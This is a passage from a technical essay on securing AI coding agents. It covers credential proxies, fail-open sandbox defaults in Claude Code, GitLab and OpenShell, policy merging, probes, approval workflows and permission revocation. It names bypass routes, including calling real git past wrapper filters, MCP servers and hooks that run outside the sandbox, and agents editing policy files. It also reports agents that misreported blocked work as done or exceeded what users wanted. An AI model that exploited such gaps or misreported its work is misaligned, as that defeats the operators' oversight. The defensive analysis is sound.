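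Permissions that the remote service enforces also shrink K, and they apply whichever program or machine sends the request. Local checks are easier to bypass. Nav's sandbox tool, cplt, puts substitutes for `git` and `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, ahead of the real programs. The substitutes block pushes to the default branch, repository deletion and about sixty other subcommands, but let the agent push to other branches. An agent can bypass them by running the real program directly, so Nav calls the check a best-effort filter and relies on server-side branch protection against an agent that is trying to get out. *agent-aws* similarly relies on AWS to refuse write actions.

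Branch protection is weaker if the token belongs to a repository administrator, who may be able to change the protection rules. Other services have only coarse permissions or fail to check them, as in the gym booking case. Cloudflare addresses this by writing the missing rules into the proxy. This is reasonable for requests that go through the proxy, but it doesn't restrict a key that someone has already stolen.

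### Where keys are kept, and what they permit

Separating where a credential is stored from what it authorizes resolves much of this dispute. Where a key is stored, whether in the environment, a proxy or a signing service, determines what a thief can take. The key's authority, such as how many repositories it opens and whether it can delete them, determines what a hijacked agent can do even if nobody steals anything. A token's lifetime is mostly a matter of storage, because it limits how long a stolen copy works.

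Thakker wants both to keep keys out of the agent's reach and to keep permissions narrow. Cloudflare's case for injection is mainly about where credentials are stored, while Nav's article is mainly about what they allow. The remaining disagreement is over which to prioritize, and there is little evidence on that. In the most expensive recent agent incident that Thakker has seen, agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. Hiding the account's keys would probably not have reduced the bill, but a spending limit would have. Nav has never caught an agent deleting a repository, but it argues that credentials permit irreversible actions and that preventing them takes little effort.

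Product checks can also miss how much access a credential grants. DZone published a test in which a search of the environment inside a running Docker sandbox found no keys, although the agent had just made dozens of API calls. This is good evidence about where keys are stored, but the result would have been the same if the proxy had held an administrator's key.

An experiment could separate theft of a key from its misuse inside the agent's environment by giving agents the same tasks and attacks in four configurations: a key in the environment or behind a proxy, each with broad or narrow permissions. Investigators would test whether each credential the attacker obtained worked from a different machine, and compare the remote service's data before and after each run. If theft and misuse are separate problems, moving the key behind the proxy should sharply reduce thefts but barely change the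 damage done from inside the environment, as long as the proxy adds the key to every request for the host. Narrower permissions should reduce the damage wherever the key is held, but might also prevent agents from completing some legitimate tasks.

This would not show whether proxies make operators careless. To find that out, investigators would have to compare key permissions in real deployments with and without a proxy, for agents that do similar work.

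## What happens when a layer has no policy or fails to start

A proxy that adds keys to requests protects nothing if it never starts, and very little if nobody has specified which requests it should refuse. This suggests that every layer needs an explicit policy. Products differ widely in what they do without one, and behavior can vary even within one product. OpenShell refuses every outside connection if the operator writes no network rules, but if the operator names a host and leaves out the `protocol` field, the listed programs can send any request to that host.

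Some controls have a policy but can't run because the machine lacks something they need. A control fails closed if the agent then stops, and fails open if the agent continues without protection.

### Controls that cannot start

Claude Code's shell sandbox is off by default. On Linux it needs two programs that many machines lack: bubblewrap, and socat, which relays traffic to the proxy. On Windows it runs only through WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. According to Anthropic, if a required program is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. If an administrator sets `failIfUnavailable` to true, Claude Code refuses to start instead.

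The sandbox can also start with a layer missing. On Linux, the seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets is optional. Without it, the sandbox still enforces the file and network limits, but a command may be able to connect to other programs on the machine through their sockets.

GitLab's agent platform runs agents as jobs called "flows" on runners, the servers that also build and test software. It wraps each flow in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a package that isolates a whole process. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists two conditions for this: the job's container image must include the runtime, and the job must be able to create user and mount namespaces. If either condition isn't met, the flow runs anyway, with a warning in the job log. No network rules apply, so the flow can reach any destination its runner can reach.

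A developer can easily cause this by accident. A project can choose its own image with one line in a configuration file, such as GitLab's example, `image: python:3.11-slim`. That standard image presumably lacks the runtime, so a developer who only wanted a particular version of Python would also remove the sandbox. The flow would probably still succeed, and few people read the log of a successful job.

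In version 19.6, GitLab added an option called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". The owner of a top-level group can switch it on for every project in the group, and no project can switch it off in its own file. The option looks for a command named `srt` in the job. GitLab says this cannot guarantee isolation for a project with its own image or set-up script, because these determine what the command is. GitLab suggests a firewall on the runner's host as a firmer limit, since the job does not control it.

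OpenShell's file rules have a similar default, `compatibility: best_effort`. If the kernel has no Landlock, the sandbox starts without those rules and records a high-severity finding. The agent can then open any file its user account can open, although the network namespace, the seccomp filter and the loss of administrator rights still apply. OpenShell also skips paths that don't exist. Skipping one path is probably harmless, since Landlock rules grant access and omitting one only removes access. But NVIDIA warns that if none of the paths can be opened, the sandbox has no kernel limits on files. With `hard_requirement`, OpenShell does not start in any of these cases.

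Failing open is usually a design choice in the product built around the sandbox. When someone launches Anthropic's runtime directly, it does not start if its settings file is empty, unreadable or invalid. If there is no settings file in the usual place, it starts but blocks the network and limits writes to a few built-in paths. Anthropic therefore advises users not to take a clean start as proof that their settings loaded. GitLab uses the same runtime but separately chose to let flows run without it.

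### Controls that only log or see too little

In the inventory example, OpenShell's rule on methods and paths needed the line `enforcement: enforce`. Without it, the rule runs in audit mode, so OpenShell would log a request to delete the repository but still let it reach GitHub.

NVIDIA recommends auditing rules before enforcing them and calls skipping this step a common mistake, because an untested rule can break the agent's work. The operator reviews the log, corrects the rules and then switches to enforcement. This is sensible for rules whose violations can be undone. However, the log contains only requests the agent has already made, and longer auditing only partly solves this problem. A request that a release script sends once a month may be missing from a week's log, and enforcement would then block it.

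Audit mode applies only to rules on individual requests, so OpenShell still refuses connections to hosts that are not in the policy. OpenShell does not log methods and paths for an endpoint without a `protocol` field. Adding `protocol: rest` with the preset `access: full` enables this log but still permits every request.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime has a gap of this kind on Linux. It always denies writes to certain dangerous files, such as Git hooks and shell start-up files in the project's root directory. On macOS, it checks for these files whenever a process writes, but on Linux it compiles the list once, at launch, after a brief search of the subdirectories. If the agent clones a second repository during the session, the list does not cover that repository's hooks. Anthropic tells users that, after an unattended run, they should review anything the session created.

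### Actions that take a route outside the sandbox

Claude Code's hooks and local MCP servers, like its file tools, run directly on the host, outside the shell sandbox. Suppose the operator of the inventory task lets shell commands connect only to `api.github.com` but has also installed a local MCP server that can read files and fetch web pages. If the agent sends the inventory through that server, the traffic bypasses the sandbox's proxy, even if the shell policy is correct. The only remaining check would be a permission rule on the MCP tool, which applies before the call, based on what the call appears to do.

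For this reason, Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. The same limits then apply to file tools, hooks and local MCP servers as to the shell.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reaches a similar view by comparing four agents. Pirch and colleagues divided open-source agents of the OpenClaw type into four groups and took the project with the most stars on GitHub from each:

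- OpenClaw itself, which aims at broad functionality;
- IronClaw, which makes security a main goal;
- Nanobot, which keeps its code small;
- NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a secured environment.

IronClaw runs tools in WebAssembly, a format for programs that can use only what their host gives them. These tools can access files only in the workspace and contact only addresses on an allowlist. But these limits apply only to tools that the agent calls directly, and calls through an MCP server bypass them. Despite its focus on security, IronClaw has the same kind of gap as Claude Code's shell sandbox. Nanobot's small codebase is easier to audit, but Pirch and colleagues distinguish auditability from isolation.

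NemoClaw starts the entire agent in a sandbox. Pirch and colleagues judge that this removes most of their concerns about unprotected routes, and they found no other agent in the comparison that filters network traffic across all its channels. They report that one reason projects choose this design is that adding security to an existing agent is difficult and error-prone, while a wrapper leaves the agent's many features unchanged.

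A boundary around the whole agent does not isolate the components inside it from each other. In NemoClaw, an agent can still register arbitrary tools, and a malicious skill could replace a trusted tool with another program. The comparison also covers only one project per group, so its findings apply more to these four projects than to each approach in general. Pirch and colleagues exclude coding agents because they consider their environments more tightly controlled. That seems to overstate the control over an agent whose hooks and MCP servers run on the host by default.

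Putting everything inside the sandbox also has drawbacks. The operator must let the harness write to its own configuration directory, so an agent could add a hook there that runs outside the sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code normally. Anthropic advises denying writes to the specific files from which Claude Code loads its configuration. Tools that need the network may also stop working. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* describes flows in repositories that configure their own MCP servers, which fail inside the sandbox with proxy errors and timeouts. The flows eventually finish, but they waste time on retries, and users cannot easily tell a real error from a connection that the sandbox was supposed to block.

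GitLab lets a project define a set-up script, for example to install packages, that runs outside the sandbox, before it starts. The script runs with the credentials of whoever triggers the flow, including their access token, rather than those of the person who wrote it. GitLab warns that anyone who can change the configuration file can therefore influence what runs in other users' environments.

### The defaults side by side

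The table gives the defaults that the three companies documented between June and November 2026.

| Product | Layer | Default | Consequence | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell sandbox | Off | Commands have the user's own access | `sandbox.enabled: true` |
| Claude Code | Shell sandbox that cannot start | Warns and continues | Commands have the user's own access | `failIfUnavailable: true` |
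| Claude Code | File tools, hooks, local MCP servers | Run on the host | The shell sandbox does not limit them | Run all of Claude Code in a sandbox, container or virtual machine |
| GitLab flows | Sandbox that cannot start | Warns and continues | The flow can reach whatever its runner can | "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", and a firewall outside the job |
| GitLab flows | Set-up script | Runs before the sandbox | The script has the user's token and no limits | Security review of each change to the file |
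| OpenShell | File rules (Landlock) | `best_effort` | The agent may run without kernel limits on files | `compatibility: hard_requirement` |
| OpenShell | Request rules | `audit` | The proxy forwards forbidden requests | `enforcement: enforce` |
| OpenShell | Endpoint without `protocol` | Checks host, port and program | Any request to the host gets through | `protocol: rest` with specific rules |

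### Arguments for failing open and failing closed

The companies that ship permissive defaults give practical reasons. GitLab says its fallback lets flows continue when sandboxing isn't possible, and alerts users. NVIDIA recommends Ubuntu 22.04 or later for Landlock, but the default security settings on Ubuntu 24.04 and later stop bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so a machine can be ready for one vendor's sandbox but not another's. A product that refused to start on all such machines would lose users who might have added the missing package later.

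Work can also stop for reasons unrelated to security. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records an incident on 3 June in which a change to the default configuration made flows fail when the sandbox was on, because the sandbox's proxy did not support a type of connection that the flows now needed. New projects and others using the default set-up could not start flows until GitLab released a fix. The sandbox fails open if it cannot start, but that fallback did not help, presumably because the sandbox started normally.

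Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for denying access by default in 1975, calling the principle "fail-safe defaults". A mechanism that grants access only by explicit permission tends to fail by refusing a legitimate request, and users soon complain. A mechanism that lists what to exclude tends to fail by allowing something it should not, which may go unnoticed in normal use. GitLab similarly says that one of its flows "can run fine and still be unprotected". Pirch and colleagues add that an agent's protection has to hold even when an attacker controls the model's output, which it cannot do if it was never active.

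A small calculation shows why a few unprotected machines matter. Suppose 5% of a company's runners cannot create the sandbox, and an attacker's text reaches the agent in 20 separate flows on randomly chosen runners. The chance that at least one of these flows has no sandbox is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the sandbox failed closed, the company would instead lose one flow in 20 until someone repaired the runners. An attacker needs only one runner where the sandbox fails open. With failing closed, the lost work would be proportional to the number of broken runners, and each failed job would identify one of them.

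The vendors' recommendations are more alike than their defaults. NVIDIA recommends `best_effort` for development and `hard_requirement` wherever a gap in file isolation is unacceptable. Anthropic describes `failIfUnavailable` as a setting for organizations that treat the sandbox as a security gate. Whether a person is present probably matters most when choosing between failing open and failing closed. A developer at a terminal sees the warning, and Claude Code uses its ordinary permission prompts for commands that cannot run in the sandbox. An unattended flow has neither safeguard, so the case for failing closed is much stronger. It is strongest when an operator has removed other checks because of the sandbox, such as by letting commands run without approval.

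### How partial policies combine with defaults

Most operators write a few rules rather than a complete policy, and the product combines these with its defaults and with rules from other people, such as an administrator and a project's developers.

Claude Code combines administrator and developer settings differently depending on the type of setting. For a yes-or-no setting such as `failIfUnavailable`, the administrator's value replaces the developer's. For a list, it merges everyone's entries. If an administrator blocks reads of the home directory and allows only the project, a developer could add `~/.aws` to the list of readable paths and make the cloud credentials readable again. To prevent this, the administrator has to set `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`. A similar setting exists for network domains. Anthropic notes that the list of commands that run outside the sandbox has no such lock,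 so developers can always extend it.

The same rule can mean different things in different settings files. The path `.` refers to the project in a project's settings, but to `~/.claude` in the user's personal settings. If a user copies the rules "deny the home directory, allow `.`" from the project's settings to their personal settings, the project's files become unreadable, though the user will at least notice this at once.

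GitLab gives administrators a choice of two modes for network rules. Let B be the built-in domains that every flow can reach, A the administrator's allowlist, P the project's allowlist, and D all the domains that either of them denies. If a denial takes priority over a permission, as it does in Claude Code, a flow can reach

- in flexible mode: B ∪ ((A ∪ P) \ D)
- in strict mode: B ∪ (A \ D)

In strict mode, a project can only shrink the administrator's list, but in flexible mode it can also extend it. A single line may add GitLab's list of more than 100 recommended domains, mainly package registries and development tools. This list is off by default, and a project in flexible mode can turn it on even if the administrator has left it off. It includes public file storage and a site for sharing snippets of text, and GitLab warns that the agent could use such domains to send data out. A newer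 feature for approving tool calls, still in beta, avoids this problem because, according to GitLab, a project's rules can only match the group's rules or be stricter. By default, agents may use tools that read but need approval for tools that write or delete.

When a rule is missing, the product applies a default, often one the vendor chose. Anthropic's runtime blocks changes to a repository's Git configuration by default, but GitLab's settings for flows allow them. That permission applies to any project that doesn't mention Git in its own policy. Git's configuration can name programs for Git to run, so this matters much more in a repository that someone will use again than in a job whose files disappear when it ends. It would help if each product could print the merged policy with the origin of each rule. Claude Code comes close, with a panel that shows the resolved sandbox settings.

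### Testing a policy from inside

The reliable way to find out what a sandbox enforces is to try something harmless that it should refuse. GitLab recommends this because its rules are "easy to get wrong", and GitLab describes a test flow that prints its own evidence. An operator can derive suitable probes from the documented rules:

| Probe | With the sandbox | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Write an empty file in the working directory | Succeeds | Succeeds |
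| Write an empty file in the home directory | Refused | Succeeds |
| Read a dummy file in `~/.ssh` | Refused | Succeeds |
| Request a page from the GitLab server | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Request a public page from a host that is not on the list | Refused | Succeeds if the runner has internet access |

The two probes that should always succeed help catch a faulty test. If the flow has no working network, every request fails, which looks like strict enforcement. The dummy file is needed for a similar reason, because reading a file that does not exist fails with or without a sandbox. GitLab's set-up script runs outside the sandbox in the same job, so it can create the dummy file and run the same probes first for comparison. If a request fails both inside and outside the sandbox, something else is blocking it, perhaps the runner's firewall.

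The operator can also test how the lists combine by requesting a domain that the project's file allows but the administrator's list lacks. The request should succeed in flexible mode and fail in strict mode. GitLab reads the project's file only from the default branch, so the operator has to merge the file before testing, or the test will check the old policy.

An operator who tests a ban on deletion on a real repository will lose it if OpenShell is still in audit mode. Trying to delete a nonexistent repository is safe. In audit mode, that request reaches GitHub, which returns its own error. In enforcement mode, OpenShell's proxy returns `403 Forbidden` with a description of the violated rule, which distinguishes it from a 403 sent by GitHub. For file rules, OpenShell records at start-up which version of Landlock it is using and how many rules it applied. A count of zero shows that something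 went wrong.

The evidence should come from the output of the commands or from the server that receives the requests. An agent's own summary is unreliable. In Singh and Srinivasa's tests, the agent claimed to have published reports that the mediator had blocked. The operator also has to repeat the probes through the shell, the file tools, each MCP server and any hooks, because a probe that is blocked in the shell may still succeed through another route.

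An operator can run the probes at the start of every job and stop the job if a probe that should be blocked succeeds. This would also catch a program named `srt` that does nothing, which GitLab's own option would miss. The check catches mistakes, such as a changed image or an old kernel. However, someone trying to avoid the sandbox could replace the probing programs too, and then only a limit outside the job, such as the runner's firewall, would still work.

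## Who may change the policy while the agent runs

Probes at the start of a job show what the sandbox enforces at that moment. The results hold only until the policy changes, and operators often have good reason to change it. Suppose the local checks in the inventory task fail because a Python package is missing. Under a fixed policy that allows only `api.github.com`, the agent can't install the package and the task ends. An operator who can add the package registry during the run can keep the work going, but the agent may then keep access to the registry long after the installation.

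An operator can review and test a fixed policy once, and then know what a hijacked agent could reach at any point in the run. But a fixed policy blocks work that its author did not foresee, which tempts authors to write broad rules. A changeable policy can start narrow, but people add rules to meet immediate needs, and nothing in the agent's work reminds them to remove old ones. The policy can widen until it hardly limits anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that many users add blanket permissions, such as unrestricted shell access, for convenience.

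### Fixed file rules and reloadable network rules

According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, OpenShell locks the rules for files and processes when the operator creates the sandbox, and changing them requires destroying the sandbox and creating a new one. The operator can change network rules while the agent works.

This division matches how OpenShell enforces each kind of rule. A process can't remove its Landlock rules, while the proxy can load new network rules at any time. A careless approval during the run can therefore give the agent access to another host, but it can't make more of the file system readable.

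Withdrawing a permission is harder than granting one. When new rules affect a host whose HTTP requests the proxy inspects, OpenShell closes existing connections before it forwards another request, so the next request has to satisfy the new rules. It does not interrupt raw streams that are already open, such as WebSocket connections or traffic that the proxy does not decrypt. A program with an open WebSocket could keep exchanging messages with a host that the operator has just removed. To be sure of stopping the exchange, the operator would also have to end the program.

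### From a refused request to a lasting rule

NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* describes how operators approve destinations in NemoClaw, which runs agents in OpenShell sandboxes. If the agent in the inventory task needs a package from `pypi.org`, the process goes as follows:

1. The package installer tries to connect. No rule matches, so OpenShell blocks the connection.
2. The operator's terminal shows a pending request with the host, the port, the program and, if available, the HTTP method and path.
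3. The operator presses `a` to approve the request or `x` to reject it.
4. After an approval, OpenShell adds the destination to the running policy, and later connections that match the new rule go through.
5. The rule lasts as long as the sandbox. It survives a restart, as NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026) explains, but disappears when the operator destroys and recreates the sandbox.
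6. To allow the destination in future sandboxes too, the operator has to add it to the policy file or apply a preset.

The approval therefore ends when the sandbox does, even if the installation remains. A sandbox can easily outlast its first task, because OpenShell's command for creating one keeps it running by default after the initial program ends. If an operator approves three destinations a week in a sandbox that exists for 26 weeks, 78 are open at the end. If the agent needed each destination for only two days and the approvals expired then, an average of about 0.86 would be open at any time (3 × 2/7).

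An approved rule may also cover more than the request that prompted it. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, OpenShell drafts rules by grouping refused connections by host, port and program. It adds methods and paths only if it has samples of the requests. Without samples, approving one download allows that program to send anything to the host. The operator can also approve all pending rules at once by pressing one key and confirming.

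The policy advisor, which is off by default, lets the agent propose a narrower rule after a refusal. The draft may name one program, one method and one path. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it, and the agent receives the reason for a rejection, such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only." NVIDIA tells developers to judge the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation as supporting context. This is sensible, because a hijacked agent can give a convincing reason for a harmful rule.

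A draft change to OpenShell from May 2026 would remove the developer from some of these decisions. As zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, describes it, a program analyses each proposed rule and sends it to a person if the rule would do any of the following:

- reach the address range that cloud providers use to issue credentials;
- let a program use a credential over a protocol that the proxy can't inspect;
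- give a program access to a new host for which the sandbox holds a credential;
- allow a new HTTP method on a host that the program already reaches with a credential.

If the operator has turned on automatic approval, OpenShell accepts any other proposal in about a second, whereas Progent's solver automatically accepts only policies no broader than the current one. The four conditions in the draft mostly protect credentials. A rule that let curl upload files to a stranger's server would apparently meet none of them if the sandbox held no credential for that server. In the inventory task, such an upload is the leak the operator wants to prevent.

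### Opening the network for one phase

If the operator knows the order of the work in advance, a program can change the rules without asking anyone. Cloudflare gives an example in which the network is open only while npm, a package manager for JavaScript, installs a project's dependencies:

```js
await sandbox.setOutboundHandler("allowHosts", {
  allowedHostnames: ["github.com", "npmjs.org"],
});
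await sandbox.exec("npm install");
await sandbox.setOutboundHandler("noHttp");
```

The operator's function `allowHosts` forwards requests only to the listed hosts, and the operator's function `noHttp` refuses every request. All three calls run in the operator's program outside the sandbox, so the agent can't reopen the network.

Installing a package can run the package's code, which can contact both hosts during the first phase. An operator should therefore bring sensitive files into the sandbox only after closing the network. In the inventory task, this would protect `data/servers.csv` during installation. But the agent has to upload its report after the checks, so a later phase must reopen access to GitHub, and the agent could then send the inventory instead of the report. A schedule also requires the operator to know in advance what each phase needs. If the agent finds during the checks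 that it needs another package, someone has to decide whether to reopen the network.

### How carefully people approve

Adjustable policies usually rely on a person to decide on changes. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but does not give the number of users, the period or the method of comparison. The figure also does not show whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully.

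Anthropic also reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. This high rate could mean that users approve without reading, or that they read carefully and their agents mostly ask for harmless things. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring how often users accept harmful requests.

NVIDIA's red team recommends fresh approvals. It considers "allow-once / run-many" inadequate, although letting one approval cover many later actions would reduce prompts. In the package example, the operator approves `pypi.org` for one known installation, but a lasting rule also covers a later connection that an injected instruction causes. NVIDIA's own product, NemoClaw, handles approvals this way, so by default it does not follow the red team's advice.

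If an agent connects to a new host 40 times, a lasting rule requires one decision, while the red team's approach of asking for fresh approval each time requires 40, which would probably make people careless again. To avoid this, the red team recommends letting ordinary work in the workspace proceed without approval, allowing specific known exceptions, and keeping manual approval as a rare fallback.

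Other companies have a second model review the requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that with Auto-review, OpenAI's Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Like Anthropic's 84%, this figure measures interruptions, not mistakes. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the writable directories, network access and protected paths stay the same and only who decides on requests to go beyond them is different.

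Anthropic reports that its reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 52 actions were not a random sample, and even a random sample that small would leave the true miss rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had asked Claude to clean up a pull request, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, it relied on an earlier approval of a similar action. A model reviewer can therefore extend one approval to later, similar actions even when no lasting rule exists.

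### Revoking authority when its purpose ends

A permission could instead last for one subtask and then end automatically. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this option and presents Portico, a monitor that grants and revokes temporary permissions. The title refers to a temporary permission that an agent can still use after the subtask that justified it has ended.

Before the task, someone writes a contract that lists the initial permissions, the possible extensions, the events that end each extension, and actions that are always forbidden. In the paper's example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it over to `src/serialization.py`:

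| Agent's action | Portico's response |
|---|---|
| Starts the task | Offers the API file, its test file and the test command |
| Tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses, because the contract never allows it |
| Requests access to the serialization file | Grants it, because the contract lists this extension |
| Reads and edits the serialization file | Allows both |
| Runs the tests, which pass | Revokes access to the serialization file |
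| Tries to use the old permission again | Refuses |

The agent receives each permission as a handle, an opaque reference that the monitor looks up in its own records. For every use, Portico checks that the handle belongs to this task and to a grant that is still open, and that it covers this file and this kind of access. When the grant closes, the handle disappears from the options the model sees on its next turn, and Portico refuses any attempt to use it from memory. If α is a permission that depends only on this grant, Vₜ is the set of permissions the agent can use at turn t, and c is the first turn after Portico processes the closing event, then

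α ∉ Vₜ for every t ≥ c

The agent can't extend or end a grant by what it writes. The events that close a grant come from outside the model, for example from tests the monitor itself started, the program that manages the workflow, or a person. Another grant for the same file requires a new event from outside the model.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the same permissions at the same turns but never revoked them.

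| Measurement | Portico | Same grants, no revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later reread allowed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later forbidden write, in fixed sequences of actions | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Later file, git or network action, scripted agent | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The same, with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

This confirms that the mechanism works, but the split follows almost directly from the design, since the second version could not refuse. In the last test, the model was told to reuse the permission after the grant had closed. Santos-Grueiro therefore does not present these tests as estimates of how often agents misuse old permissions.

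Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to the choice between fixed and adjustable policies. It used 37 coding tasks and ran each five times. Most of the tasks needed more access than the initial permissions allowed.

| Policy | Completed runs | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Broad fixed allowlist | 97% | 92% |
| Initial permissions only | 21% | 100% |
| Initial permissions with grants and revocation | 87% | 100% |

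The narrow fixed policy blocked most of the work, and temporary grants recovered most of what it had blocked. But the same contract supplied both the rules and the scoring, so the 100% partly reflects how the study defined success. The grants also came only from extensions the contract's author had listed in advance. Portico is in effect a fixed outer limit with adjustable permissions inside it, so it would refuse a file that nobody had anticipated, just as a fixed policy would.

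Revocation can also end a permission too early. The version without revocation completed all 42 combinations of task and model on real Python projects, while Portico completed 31. Some contracts closed a grant before the agent had finished or gave it no way to reopen one, and some models did not request access again. The study did not measure how long people need to write good contracts, which could matter as much as the drop in completed tasks.

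Portico's protection covers only actions that pass through its tools, and the agent may retain a file's contents after losing access to it. Revocation would not have stopped the inventory leak if the agent had already read or copied the file. The operator still needs labels or a check on outgoing content to prevent such a leak.

### Protecting the policy from the agent

Limits on approval don't work if the agent can edit the policy file. In Nav's cplt, the policy is a file in the repository, but cplt reads the last committed version, not the one on disk. The sandbox also blocks writes to the file. The file has two parts, one for rules that deny access and one for requests for more access. The deny rules apply immediately, because they can only make the policy stricter. The requests have no effect until the developer accepts them, and cplt ties that acceptance to a hash of the file, so any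 later edit cancels it.

Reading the last commit is not enough, because cplt lets the agent make commits. If the agent could write to the policy file, it could commit a version with fewer denials, and cplt would presumably use that version in the next session. Nav acknowledges that on Linux the file stays writable unless bubblewrap is available.

GitLab applies only the policy file on the default branch, even to flows that run from another branch, according to GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax*. Branch protection and merge request approval therefore control changes to the file, as GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* explains. A flow that can open merge requests could still propose a weaker policy, but a person would have to accept it. A project whose settings let the agent's account merge its own changes would lose this protection.

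An organization can also set rules that projects and developers can't loosen. Products combine these rules with local ones in different ways:

| Design | Example | Can a local rule loosen the policy? | Can a local rule tighten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central policy replaces local rules | OpenShell's global policy, Docker's organization policies | No | No |
| Local rules must be at least as strict | GitLab's rules for tool approval | No | Yes |
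| A central denylist takes priority | NVIDIA's red team's advice | Only outside the denylist | Yes |

NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that OpenShell rejects changes to individual sandboxes while a global policy is in force. Docker's *Local policy* describes a similar effect, in which local rules, including those that deny access, become inactive. This gives the organization a predictable policy, but a developer can't add restrictions for an unusually sensitive project. GitLab's design avoids that problem. The red team's version allows approvals during the run but blocks access to the most sensitive files, whatever the user approves.

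### Measuring fixed and adjustable policies

A fair comparison would test the same agents under five policies: a broad fixed one, a narrow fixed one, and three adjustable ones that differ in whether approvals last for the life of the sandbox, for a single use, or until a subtask ends. Some tasks should need a resource that the policy's author could not have foreseen, since listing every extension in advance favours systems like Portico. Attacks should occur before, during and after each approved subtask, because most of the damage from a lasting approval occurs after the subtask ends.

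Researchers would measure completed tasks, harmful actions and the time people spend on approvals. They would also count the permitted combinations of program, host and method that the agent no longer needs, to see whether adjustable policies widen over weeks of use. If agents could do almost as much work with approvals that expire after each subtask as with lasting ones, there would be little reason to use lasting ones.

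Measuring whether reviewers become careless is the hardest part. Investigators would have to mix known harmful requests into developers' normal work and compare the share the developers catch early on with the share they catch later. To reliably detect a fall in that share from 90% to 80%, they would need about 200 harmful requests in each period. If one request in 50 were harmful, that would mean about 20,000 prompts. Making harmful requests more common would shorten the study, but it would also keep the reviewers unusually alert.
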